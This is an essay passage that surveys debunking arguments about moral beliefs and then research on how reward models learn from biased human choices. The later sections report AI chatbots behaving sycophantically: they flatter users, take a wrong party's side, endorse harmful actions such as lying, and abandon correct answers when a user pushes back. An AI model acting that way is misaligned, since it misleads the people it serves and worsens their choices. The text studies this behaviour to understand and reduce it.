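MacKenzie thinks that people who endorse a value are under rational pressure to live by it, much as people who set themselves a goal have to take steps towards it or give it up. Ruth doesn't feel this pressure as long as she believes she is already kind to animals. Her choices after seeing how the pigs live would therefore be better evidence of what she values than her earlier shopping. If she felt terrible and still bought the same pork, ignorance would no longer explain her choice. She might be weak-willed,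 or she might care about pigs but not enough to give up six dollars for them.

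## Whether a biased origin discredits a moral belief

Ruth also believes that pigs matter less than people. Suppose she learns that she believes this because humans evolved to favour their own kind and her parents brought her up on pork. She might feel she should now be less sure, but the belief's dubious origin doesn't settle whether she should give it up. Every belief has some cause, and people sometimes reach true beliefs for bad reasons.

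### Joyce's pill

The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. A man discovers that he has believed this for years only because someone once slipped him the pill. The pill would have had the same effect whoever won, so he has lost his reason for thinking that Napoleon lost, though he hasn't learned that Napoleon won. He should suspend judgement until he finds better evidence. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater, because it removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief.

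Arguments that try to debunk moral beliefs have the same form.

1. People hold a certain moral belief because of a certain process.
2. That process does not track moral truth.
3. So the belief is unjustified, unless people have some other support for it.

The first premise is about what caused the belief, and scientists can test it. The second is about whether those causes are a good guide to the truth. Even if both premises are right, the belief may still be true, as the man's belief about Waterloo is.

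An evolutionary origin does not establish the second premise by itself. Natural selection presumably gave people their basic grasp of numbers, but it did so because correct answers were useful. Someone who sees three wolves enter a wood and two leave is safer if she gets the subtraction right. A debunker has to show that moral beliefs, unlike beliefs about numbers, would have helped our ancestors survive even if they were false.

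### Evolution and the whole of morality

Joyce and the philosopher Sharon Street argue that this is true of morality in general. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) starts from judgements that people make in nearly every culture, such as that they should help those who help them and owe more to their own children than to strangers. She then imagines creatures with the opposite judgements. A creature that saw danger as a reason to do something would run off cliffs, and one that thought it should attack its young would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to help their offspring and those who have groomed them.

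Street argues that natural selection shaped simple tendencies, such as an urge to protect one's young, rather than finished moral beliefs. These tendencies then strongly influenced the judgements people made by reflection. If humans had evolved like lions, men might feel that they should kill another male's offspring. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, but her argument depends on the outline being right.

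Sharon Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad, or right or wrong, independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist has to explain how truths about value relate to the evolutionary pressures on people's judgements. If they are unrelated, people's judgements might be true, but only by luck.

Street rejects the reply that people can correct evolution's influence by reflecting on their values. She argues that they can only test some value judgements against others. She compares this to cleaning something with dirty tools, because if evolution distorted all their value judgements, the ones they use for testing are distorted too.

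The realist may say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better science. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface helps an animal survive by linking a situation to a useful response. The judgement that one should return a favour could work the same way, by getting people to cooperate. This explanation doesn't require moral truths, and she thinks it also shows more clearly why people make these judgements rather than others.

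Joyce concludes that people's moral beliefs are unjustified, whereas Street finds such scepticism far-fetched and rejects moral realism to avoid it. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2021) presents both as arguing that if moral realism is true, people's moral beliefs are systematically unjustified.

Some realists defend the view that natural selection favoured people who could find moral truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that this view is less implausible than most people assume, and that the three main objections to it fail. Other realists try to explain how evolved moral beliefs could be true without relying on that view. Suppose that pleasure is usually good. Natural selection made people enjoy food and company and also think that enjoyment was good, so they would have reached a true belief even though they weren't selected for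 finding moral truths. This shows how a moral belief could be both evolved and true, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that pleasure is good, because the explanation assumes that it is.

### If moral truth depends on human attitudes

Street prefers a view on which moral truth comes from people's attitudes. On one version, constructivism, a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she does after making all her value judgements consistent with each other and with the facts. On this view, it is no coincidence that evolved judgements are often true, because evolution gave people their starting attitudes, and the truth about value is whatever survives when they test those attitudes against each other. The dirty-tools objection then no longer applies, since there is no separate truth that this testing could fail to reach.

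Dale and Saad compare this with etiquette. Nobody thinks the history of table manners shows that people are wrong about which fork to use, because people's attitudes determine which fork is right. Many people think morality doesn't depend on attitudes in this way. If humans had evolved like lions, a constructivist might have to say that killing a rival's young was right for them.

Pain looks like a better example for the realist, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street replies that if pain is just a certain sensation, someone could conceivably enjoy it, and then it is hard to see why it would be bad for her. If pain is instead by definition a sensation that people are inclined to avoid, its badness depends partly on that inclination. An impartialist about welfare could accept this, because the inclination belongs to whoever is in pain and not to the onlooker deciding how much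 the pain matters.

The escape protects morality as a whole from the objection but leaves particular judgements open to doubt. In one of Street's examples, a man thinks that someone's belonging to an out-group is a reason to treat them worse. He is mistaken if he would drop this judgement after comparing it with everything else he values. A constructivist can also call framing effects errors, since few people would stand by a verdict that depended on the order of two questions.

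### Arguments against some moral beliefs

Other debunking arguments target particular moral views rather than the whole of morality. Dale and Saad mention arguments against egoism, retribution and the tendency to favour one's own species. Against retribution, a debunker might say that people came to feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer because groups did better when their members punished cheats, and that people would feel this whether or not anyone deserves it.

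Evolutionary arguments against particular moral beliefs are hard to limit to those beliefs, because evolution also explains why people love their children and pity the injured. For this reason, the philosopher Guy Kahane finds it "utterly implausible" that such arguments could discredit only a few moral beliefs, according to *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May, 2019).

The psychologist Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer rely mainly on psychology to explain why people are more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man off the footbridge. On Greene's dual-process theory, the thought of pushing someone sets off a fast emotional reaction that leads people to judge by duties and prohibitions, while slower reasoning leads them to add up the consequences, as a utilitarian would.

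Greene has two arguments for trusting the utilitarian verdicts. The first is that people object to pushing partly because the agent uses their own muscles, which is morally irrelevant. This argument needs only the finding that people respond to physical force. The second is that automatic reactions are unreliable on unfamiliar problems, because neither evolution nor culture nor personal experience has prepared people for them. That argument depends on the dual-process theory.

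### Whether there are two processes

In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. Brain areas then associated with emotion were more active when the harm was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge, than when it was impersonal. People also took longer to approve of personal harms than to condemn them (6.8 seconds compared with 5.0), as if they had to overcome a feeling first.

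The timing result depended on dilemmas that nearly everyone rejected quickly. In one, a young architect considers pushing his hated boss off a building. These quick rejections lowered the average time for condemning personal harms. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues removed the cases that almost nobody approved of, and the predicted pattern disappeared. Greene mostly accepted their criticism.

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object more generally that researchers call one answer "utilitarian" and the other "deontological", meaning based on duty, and then treat the answer as evidence of the reasoning behind it. This takes three things for granted:

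- people use no other kind of reasoning;
- each kind of reasoning always favours the same answer;
- people never make mistakes in carrying it out.

If half the participants would divert the trolley and half would not, we can't tell from the percentages alone why they split. Those who would divert it might be utilitarians, while the others follow a rule against killing. Or they might all be utilitarians who often make mistakes, or some might be guessing.

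The brain scans also don't settle whether a moral judgement comes from emotion or reasoning. The 2001 study by Greene's team found differences in brain activity between kinds of dilemma, not between people who gave different answers. The areas involved have many functions, so activity in one of them is weak evidence of emotion or of reasoning. In a later study by the same team, activity in an area associated with emotion predicted utilitarian answers.

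Other experiments gave people less chance to reason. In 2008 Greene and his colleagues had participants watch for the digit 5 in a moving stream of numbers while judging dilemmas. This slowed their utilitarian answers but not their other answers, as the theory predicts, though it didn't make utilitarian answers less common. In a later study with over 1,400 participants, neither a distracting task nor time pressure affected how often people chose to sacrifice one person to save several. In another experiment, people gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. If utilitarian judgement comes from slow reasoning, those who ended with a utilitarian answer should often have begun with a different one, but about 87 per cent of them had given the utilitarian answer from the start.

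Some evidence supports Greene. Six patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion were more willing than other people to approve of acts like pushing the man. But according to Quinlan and Cohen, the damage affected an area that Greene had linked to utilitarian judgement, so it should have made such judgements less common. Greene replied that the patients had no emotional reaction to overcome.

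Quinlan and Cohen conclude that no result could refute the theory, because its supporters can always say that a dilemma failed to arouse enough emotion. This conflicts with their claim that several results contradict it. A fairer criticism is that its clearest predictions have done badly and that its supporters have changed it in response. Quinlan and Cohen also promote a rival theory, which Cohen helped to develop. In this theory, people compare how much they value each option in a single process, and a reluctance to act by mistake makes them less willing to push the man. They say little about newer two-process theories, such as one that distinguishes the learned value of an act from the expected value of its outcome.

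If people do use a single process, Greene's second argument fails, because there is no separate emotional process to distrust.

### What a brain scan can show about right and wrong

The philosopher Selim Berker argues that brain data would add little even if Greene were right about the brain. Greene and Singer need the premise that it doesn't matter morally whether a killer uses his own hands. If that premise is true, people who rely on the difference are making a mistake, whether emotion or calm calculation leads them to it. But the premise is a judgement about what is morally relevant, and brain scans can't establish it.

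It is also hard to say what people are responding to. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will crush a bystander. This is a close, physical killing, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. So physical contact may not be what makes the footbridge case seem wrong. A better explanation might be that the man is used as a tool to stop the trolley, which is much less obviously morally irrelevant.

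Defenders of duty can argue in return that utilitarian intuitions are unreliable because they ignore something important, such as the fact that one person's gain does not compensate another for being killed. The two sides are then back to arguing about what matters morally.

Berker allows that brain data might give philosophers hints about where to look. Ordinary experiments can do more, because a researcher can change one feature of a story and see whether people's verdicts change. People may not know what their verdicts depend on, just as the shoppers who chose between identical stockings didn't know what had influenced their choice.

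### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May think that ambitious debunking arguments fail for the same reason. A debunker has to identify an influence that is both a bad guide to morality and the main basis of many moral beliefs, and Kumar and May argue that the usual candidates meet only one of these conditions.

| Influence | Clearly a bad guide? | Main basis of many moral beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
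| Wording and order | Yes | No |
| Disgust unrelated to the act | Yes | No |
| Evolved concerns, such as fairness | No | Yes |
| Automatic emotional reactions | No | Yes |

The framing studies suggest that wording matters mainly in difficult dilemmas. A disgusting smell might at most raise an act's wrongness rating from 5 to 15 out of 100, still on the same side of the scale. Disgust at a corrupt politician influences people's judgements more, but it is a response to the corruption, so it isn't clearly misleading.

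Evolution may explain why people care about harm and fairness, but Kumar and May see no reason to think that these concerns lead people away from moral truth. People decide what is right by asking who got hurt and whether the arrangement was fair, not by asking what leaves the most descendants, which would be a foolish way to decide. If morality has something to do with rules that others could reasonably accept, a tendency to return favours would lead people towards moral truth.

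Emotional reactions can also be sensitive to good reasons. In a well-known example, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Most people still condemn it, which Greene attributes to a rigid aversion. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that people are responding to the serious risk the pair took, and that only luck kept them from harm.

In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind*, May (2019) goes further and argues that moral judgement consists largely of reasoning, much of it unconscious. Someone watching the start of a film may realise that two characters are a couple who have just quarrelled, without noticing how she worked it out. People judge harmful acts in a similar way, quickly inferring what the agent intended and whether she caused the harm or only let it happen. Emotion often helps by directing attention. A man who watches a video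 about Syrian refugees may change his mind about admitting them because compassion makes him notice suffering he had overlooked.

May makes a good case that moral judgement isn't just a reflex. But people can reason well from false premises. For example, a slave owner who believed that some people were naturally fit only for slavery could have reasoned from that belief without error. May's account also doesn't settle which distinctions matter morally. A meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, with over 24,000 participants, found that people judge harm somewhat more harshly when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. A utilitarian can accept this finding and say that people are responding to something morally irrelevant.

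The dilemma also has a limit, because an influence can decide a close case without being the main basis of a belief. In the kidney studies, people were least consistent when the two patients' claims were nearly equal, which is where a small bias would make the most difference. Kumar and May accept that wording may reverse people's verdicts on difficult dilemmas they feel unsure about. They also rely on Demaree-Cotton's estimate of 80 per cent stability, which is a best case. So they show that these influences don't discredit most moral beliefs, but not that people should trust their verdicts on hard cases.

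### Comparing two similar cases

Kumar and May prefer arguments that target a pair of beliefs. In their example, Frank thinks dog fighting is wrong but factory farming is acceptable. Suppose psychologists found that he judges them differently only because dogs are familiar to him and pigs are not. He would probably agree that familiarity is irrelevant, so he can't reasonably keep both beliefs unless he finds a relevant difference between the cases.

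If someone condemns dog fighting but accepts factory farming, the inconsistency doesn't show which belief to give up. He could become consistent by approving of dog fighting. But if he is surer that dog fighting is wrong than that factory farming is acceptable, he should change his mind about factory farming.

Kumar and May give another example from a 2011 study of parole decisions, in which judges granted about 65 per cent of requests after a meal and almost none just before one. If hunger explains the difference, either the hungry judges were too harsh or the fed ones were too lenient. They warn against relying on a single study, and critics of this one found that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break, so hunger may not have been the cause.

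Such arguments can also go wrong by describing a difference too crudely. Someone who supports affirmative action for black applicants but not white ones may seem to be responding to skin colour. But if she is responding to a history of discrimination, the difference is much harder to call irrelevant.

### What people used to accept

History gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on evolution or the brain. The philosopher Michael Huemer points to practices that whole societies once accepted and most people now find monstrous, such as slavery and fights to the death for entertainment. Many who accepted them were intelligent and felt no guilt. People today feel just as sure of their views, and it would be surprising if they were the first to make no errors on this scale.

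If a society in one period approves of slavery and a society in another condemns it, they can't both be right, so at least one of them has been badly wrong without noticing. This argument works without assuming that present-day judgements are correct.

The errors tended to serve the interests of the people who made them. Slavery benefited slave owners, and its victims had no say in the laws that allowed it. Psychologists have likewise found that some people avoid learning how their choices affect others. The record therefore gives most reason to distrust judgements that benefit the people who make them at the expense of those who can't object. But self-interest doesn't explain every past cruelty, since some people burned heretics in the sincere belief that they were saving souls.

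The same record shows that people have changed their minds. Over several centuries, very different societies have moved towards treating people as equals and using less violence. Huemer takes this as evidence for moral realism, because he thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually come to recognise moral truths. But rich liberal countries may instead have spread their values through trade and power, or excluded groups may have gained enough influence to change the rules. Neither explanation requires anyone to have discovered a moral truth, though a group that gains a voice can also make others notice an injustice.

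People in any period will see the changes that led to their own views as progress, so the fact that a change brought moral views closer to ours is weak evidence that it was an improvement. We have better evidence if people changed their minds after hearing from the victims, learning that a factual claim was false or noticing an inconsistency, because these improve judgement on other subjects too. We have much less reason to think a change was an improvement if it followed only from losing a war.

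The record also doesn't show how often people correct their errors, because it leaves out the errors they haven't noticed yet. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and someone deciding what to do this year can't count on a correction that may take centuries.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

Frank's argument depended on his judgement that familiarity is morally irrelevant, and that judgement has an origin too. If he must check whether the origin is trustworthy, he will need a further judgement about what makes an origin trustworthy, and then he can ask where that one came from. The philosopher Regina Rini uses this regress to argue that people who reject a moral belief because of its psychological origin can't simply stop asking about origins when they reach a judgement they like.

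The problem looks worse for someone who wants to debunk all moral beliefs at once. May calls the attempt self-defeating, because a debunker who says no one may rely on moral judgements can't rely on one to show that evolution led people astray. The philosopher Katia Vavova similarly argues that if, for all anyone knows, the right thing to do is to stare at the sun all day, then people have no idea what morality is about, and so no reason to think that evolution pushed them away from the moral truth rather than towards it.

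A sceptic can reply that she is only borrowing her opponents' beliefs, just as an auditor can use a company's own accounts to show that they are unreliable without trusting them herself. The reply is fair, but it works only if ordinary moral beliefs, taken together, imply that evolution left people mistaken about most of morality, and they don't seem to. Judged by ordinary beliefs about fairness and kindness, evolution did rather well in selecting creatures who return favours and care for their young, even if it also made them too fond of their own group.

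The sceptic could instead refuse to let anyone assume anything about moral truth. Sinclair (2018), in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, argues that some assumptions are reasonable, and that a sceptic must show they are not without making the argument from evolution superfluous. A sceptic who could already show that nobody is entitled to assume that cruelty is wrong would not need evolution to discredit moral beliefs.

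All of people's moral beliefs could still be wrong in a way that they could never detect. Kumar and May compare this possibility to general doubts about whether the external world exists. Such doubts are hard to refute, but evolutionary biology doesn't make them much stronger. But Kumar and May concede that evolution may be a particular problem for realists who think that moral truth has nothing to do with how people think, feel or behave. These realists can't answer the problem just by showing that their moral beliefs fit together.

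People can doubt some moral judgements without falling into the regress if they may stop at judgements they have no particular reason to distrust. A detective who learns that a witness was bribed can discard that witness's testimony and rely on the others without investigating everyone who has ever testified. Kumar and May propose a similar standard, under which a debunking argument succeeds only if it is more plausible that the influence it identifies is morally irrelevant than that the belief it attacks is true. It is much clearer that a judge's lunch is irrelevant to parole than that the prisoner she saw before lunch deserved to stay in prison. In the footbridge case, people disagree about whether it matters that the man is used as a tool, so calling this irrelevant gives nobody an independent reason to approve of pushing him.

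Ruth's belief about pigs falls between these cases. She can easily accept that her parents' cooking has no bearing on how much a pig matters, so she should give up whatever confidence came from habit. But the question in dispute is whether it matters that the pig isn't human. An evolutionary explanation of why she favours humans can prompt her to look for a better reason, but it can't show whether there is one.

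## What an AI system learns from biased human choices

To train a reward model, developers need a formula that links the choices people make to the values behind them. The usual one is the logistic choice model, which the kidney researchers also used. For two answers, A and B, the probability that a person chooses A is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*βd*), where *d* = *r*(A) − *r*(B).

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are how much each answer is worth to her, *d* is the difference between them, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. The rationality parameter, *β*, measures how reliably she picks the better answer. If *β* is 0, she chooses each answer half the time. If A is better by 1, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time when *β* is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when *β* is 3.

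*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* points out that developers usually set *β* to the same number for every person and comparison. The formula therefore allows for random mistakes, but it has no term for a bias that pulls everyone towards the same wrong answer.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of her business plan. An honest answer is worth 1 to her, because it would save her from a bad investment, and a flattering one is worth 0. But flattery is pleasant to read, which adds 1.5 to its appeal when she chooses. She therefore compares 1.5 with 1, and if *β* is 1 she picks the flattering answer 62 per cent of the time. To fit that figure, a reward model has to score the flattering answer 0.5 higher than the honest one, although it is worth 1 less to her.

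More data makes this wrong estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to −1. The estimate will usually fall between about 0.1 and 0.9 with 100 comparisons, and between 0.46 and 0.54 with 10,000.

The next stage of training can make the bias worse. The user chose honesty 38 per cent of the time, but a system that simply maximises its score will flatter her every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a system from its starting point, which reduces the effect.

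### Different people, identical choices

Studying the 62 per cent more closely would not help, because people with very different values could produce it.

| User | Worth of flattery compared with honesty | Extra appeal when choosing | *β* | Chooses flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls for flattery | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 62% |
| Prefers flattery | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 62% |
| Prefers flattery more, chooses carelessly | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
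| Tends to pick what is worse for her | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 62% |

The first and last of these users would be better off with an honest chatbot and the other two with a flattering one, but a developer who sees only their choices cannot tell which of them would benefit from which chatbot.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function, which gives the value she places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which includes all her biases and lapses and turns those values into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Ruth's shopping, for instance, is compatible with any values if her planner makes her buy pork regardless of them.

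The proof assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. Whatever an AI system decides to do for her, some reward function consistent with her behaviour would make its loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule does not help us infer a person's values from her behaviour. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One is that the person values nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she values exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. A third is that she hates everything she does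 and always picks the worst option by her own standards. In general, reversing both a person's values and her way of pursuing them gives an explanation of about the same length, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

A sensible explanation, in which she has ordinary goals and weaknesses, is probably longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step informally but do not prove it. Their results also depend on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition.

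### Assumptions that break the tie

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about values and rationality that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and think an AI system would need some too.

In the flattery example, the standard model gives the wrong answer because it assumes that people have no systematic bias. If developers assumed that flattery adds 1.5 to an answer's appeal, they could subtract it and recover the true difference of −1. But they would have to estimate the 1.5, presumably from cases where they already knew which answer was better. They could also assume that the user's choice is a better guide to her values after she has seen how the investment turned out. Many people would accept this, but it is a judgement about which of her choices should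 count, and her choices alone can't establish it. Armstrong's proposal to use a lie detector needs another assumption, that people have the values they sincerely believe they have.

Researchers can also try to describe how people actually decide. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) models choices about which patient should receive a kidney as a two-step process. A person first simplifies each fact about the patients, then combines the simplified facts into a decision. In earlier interviews, some people had cared only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and others had counted how many facts favoured each patient. Models that allow for such shortcuts predicted people's choices at least as well as earlier models.

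However, a better description of a shortcut doesn't show whether the shortcut is a mistake. Someone who ignores the number of dependants may think a parent of four has no stronger claim than a parent of one, or she may just be saving effort. A system meant to serve her values should copy the rule in the first case and correct it in the second, but Cousins and colleagues' models would fit her choices equally well in both.

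### Giving less weight to suspect choices

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* builds into training the normative assumption that a choice should count for less if it looks like the result of a known bias. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability that bias explains the choice. As that probability rises, the rationality parameter *β* falls smoothly from near 1 towards 0.

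For this to work, *β* has to depend on which answer the user chose. If developers lowered it to 0.3 for every comparison between honesty and flattery, the estimated difference would be 0.5 ÷ 0.3, so the flattering answer would look better by about 1.7. If they lowered it only when the user chose flattery, and left it at 1 when she chose honesty, the best fit would put the honest answer ahead by about 0.9, close to the true figure of 1. If they used 0.2 instead of 0.3, the honest answer would be ahead by about 1.5.

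The judge's opinion about which answer is biased therefore determines the direction of the result, and the developers' settings determine its size. A user who really prefers flattery would get the same correction.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of questions that lead people into well-known errors, such as relying too much on the first number they see. They paired each correct answer with a tempting wrong one and created artificial training data in which the wrong answer was chosen three times out of four. The table shows how often a small model, Mistral 7B, then gave the correct answer on the larger collection, which has about 29,000 questions.

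| Training | Correct |
|---|---|
| None on these questions | 42.4% |
| Biased choices, fixed *β* | 1.8% |
| Biased choices, adjusted *β* | 67.6% |

The adjusted method reached 53.5 per cent even when the wrong answer won five times out of six. On the smaller collection it reached 49 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a fixed *β*, though that test had only 21 questions.

These large improvements depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. Compared with a fixed *β*, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for types the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by 1 point at most for types where it did little better than guessing. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each type of bias to correct the judge when its answers tended to be the opposite of the right ones.

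The test used no real people's choices, and every question had an answer key, which value judgements lack. To decide that bias led a user to choose a kind answer, a judge needs a view on how kind the answer should have been.

### Testing a user for bias

An AI system could also try to break the tie by changing what a user experiences and watching how she responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this would work. It models a user who repeatedly chooses between options with different, unknown success rates and learns from the results. The AI system sees which option she picks, but not whether it succeeded.

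Some biases are static, meaning that they don't depend on what the user already believes. For example, suppose an option succeeds half the time and a user mistakes two in five of its failures for successes. The option will seem to her to succeed 70 per cent of the time, so she will behave just like an unbiased user whose option really does. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can distinguish these two users by their choices alone, however long the record. When they trained classifiers on 10,000 simulated histories of each kind, the classifiers were right half the time, no better than guessing. An observer who could also see the results of the choices learned to distinguish the two.

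A person with confirmation bias discounts bad news more heavily the more she already believes in something. Simulated users with this bias often got stuck on a poor option, and after 1,000 choices they had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users. But the bias also makes them easier to detect. If the system makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 forced failures separated the two groups almost completely. A gentler version, which made an option fail only when the user chose it freely, took 27 rounds.

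The test can be this quick partly because the researchers assume every user belongs to one of two known types. A real person might keep choosing a failing option out of habit, or because she has good reason to think it will recover, and the test would class her as biased. It can also fail completely for static biases. Biechy and colleagues have not tried it on people, and they admit 16 failures in a row would drive most users away. They also say a real system should never fabricate results, and suggest showing consenting users evidence they can check for themselves that contradicts a belief, which would be more honest but probably slower.

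### Chatbots that take the user's side

AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with users or flatters them when it shouldn't. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a typical case in which someone asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

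*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. They also endorsed 47 per cent of the actions that the researchers had chosen as harmful, such as lying about having sent documents on time.

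Cheng and colleagues asked 800 participants to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that took their side and half to one that criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot took their side felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 people imagined being in disputes in which others had judged them to be wrong. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approval. Participants were just as easily influenced when they knew an AI system had written the criticism or approval.

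Participants also rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to use the same chatbot again. As in the flattery example, people preferred answers that probably served them badly.

The experiments compare approval with criticism, so they don't show whether people would have behaved better with no advice. In the live conversations, nobody knows who was at fault, and a participant who had done nothing wrong had less reason to apologise. The imagined disputes mostly avoid this problem, if the people who judged them were right about who was at fault.

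*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group without a chatbot, and its results are more reassuring. The 1,500 participants made decisions on matters such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Each participant first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. Yet the chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed for the paper had expected it to push them further apart.

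Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice still contained useful information, and that people are used to flattery and allow for it. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't drive them apart.

These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' findings. Someone deciding how to invest has little to defend, whereas someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want to hear that she behaved well. Likewise, the people who misremembered how much they had given away were those who had fallen short of their own standards.

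The two studies differ more on what people want from a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer approval to criticism, and warn that this gives companies a reason to supply approval. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people thought the more sycophantic version was less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also tested 102 other models and saw no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic. Perhaps people like agreement only up to a point, and today's chatbots are already near that point.

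### How much of the flattery comes from human raters

If sycophancy came mainly from biased raters, raters should prefer answers that agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF contains choices by paid workers, Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

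| Collection | Gap overall | Gap when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, since users are often right. That fairly describes two of the three collections. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference was much stronger than it was overall when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter, which is when agreement is most likely to do harm. The collections also differ in who the raters were and what they were asked to do, so developers may be able to reduce the bias by choosing raters and instructions carefully. The researchers did not train models on these collections, so the study doesn't show how sycophantic each one would make a model.

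AI judges now do some of the rating, and the instructions developers give them can also lead to sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude to write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning agreement. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small model with each of 20 such guides and with guides that promoted the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to be supportive, empathetic and so on wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew steadily during training but remained small, and the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they picked 20 values at random,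 some increased wrongful agreement relative to their opposites and others reduced it.

The largest measured effect involved no training. Adding a paragraph about the user before her question increased how often 14 models wrongly agreed with her, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Companies have since released newer models, and the users in the test were fictional. Still, changing raters or their instructions would not directly fix this problem, because it arises after training, from information about the user in the prompt.

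*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced two kinds of sycophancy through 13 versions of small open models. The first kind is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Models that had only learned to predict text already did this, so raters can't have caused it. These models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source, and the ranking stayed the same after later training. Some of this deference may not be a fault, since a professor's opinion is usually worth more.

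The second kind is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. Models that had only learned to predict text mostly stood by their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in more often, including versions trained on example answers but not yet on comparisons. Biased comparisons therefore cannot be the only cause, although the example answers might also have been too deferential. When the user named a different answer, most of the trained models abandoned firmly held answers nearly as often as shaky ones. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

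The evidence suggests that human bias causes some sycophancy but probably not most of it. Developers who collected unbiased comparisons would still have to deal with the sycophancy that models learn from ordinary text, example answers and poorly written marking guides.

### Stronger biases than people have

People often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that language models show this bias more strongly than people do in moral dilemmas. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cites their study as evidence that models can acquire biases during fine-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

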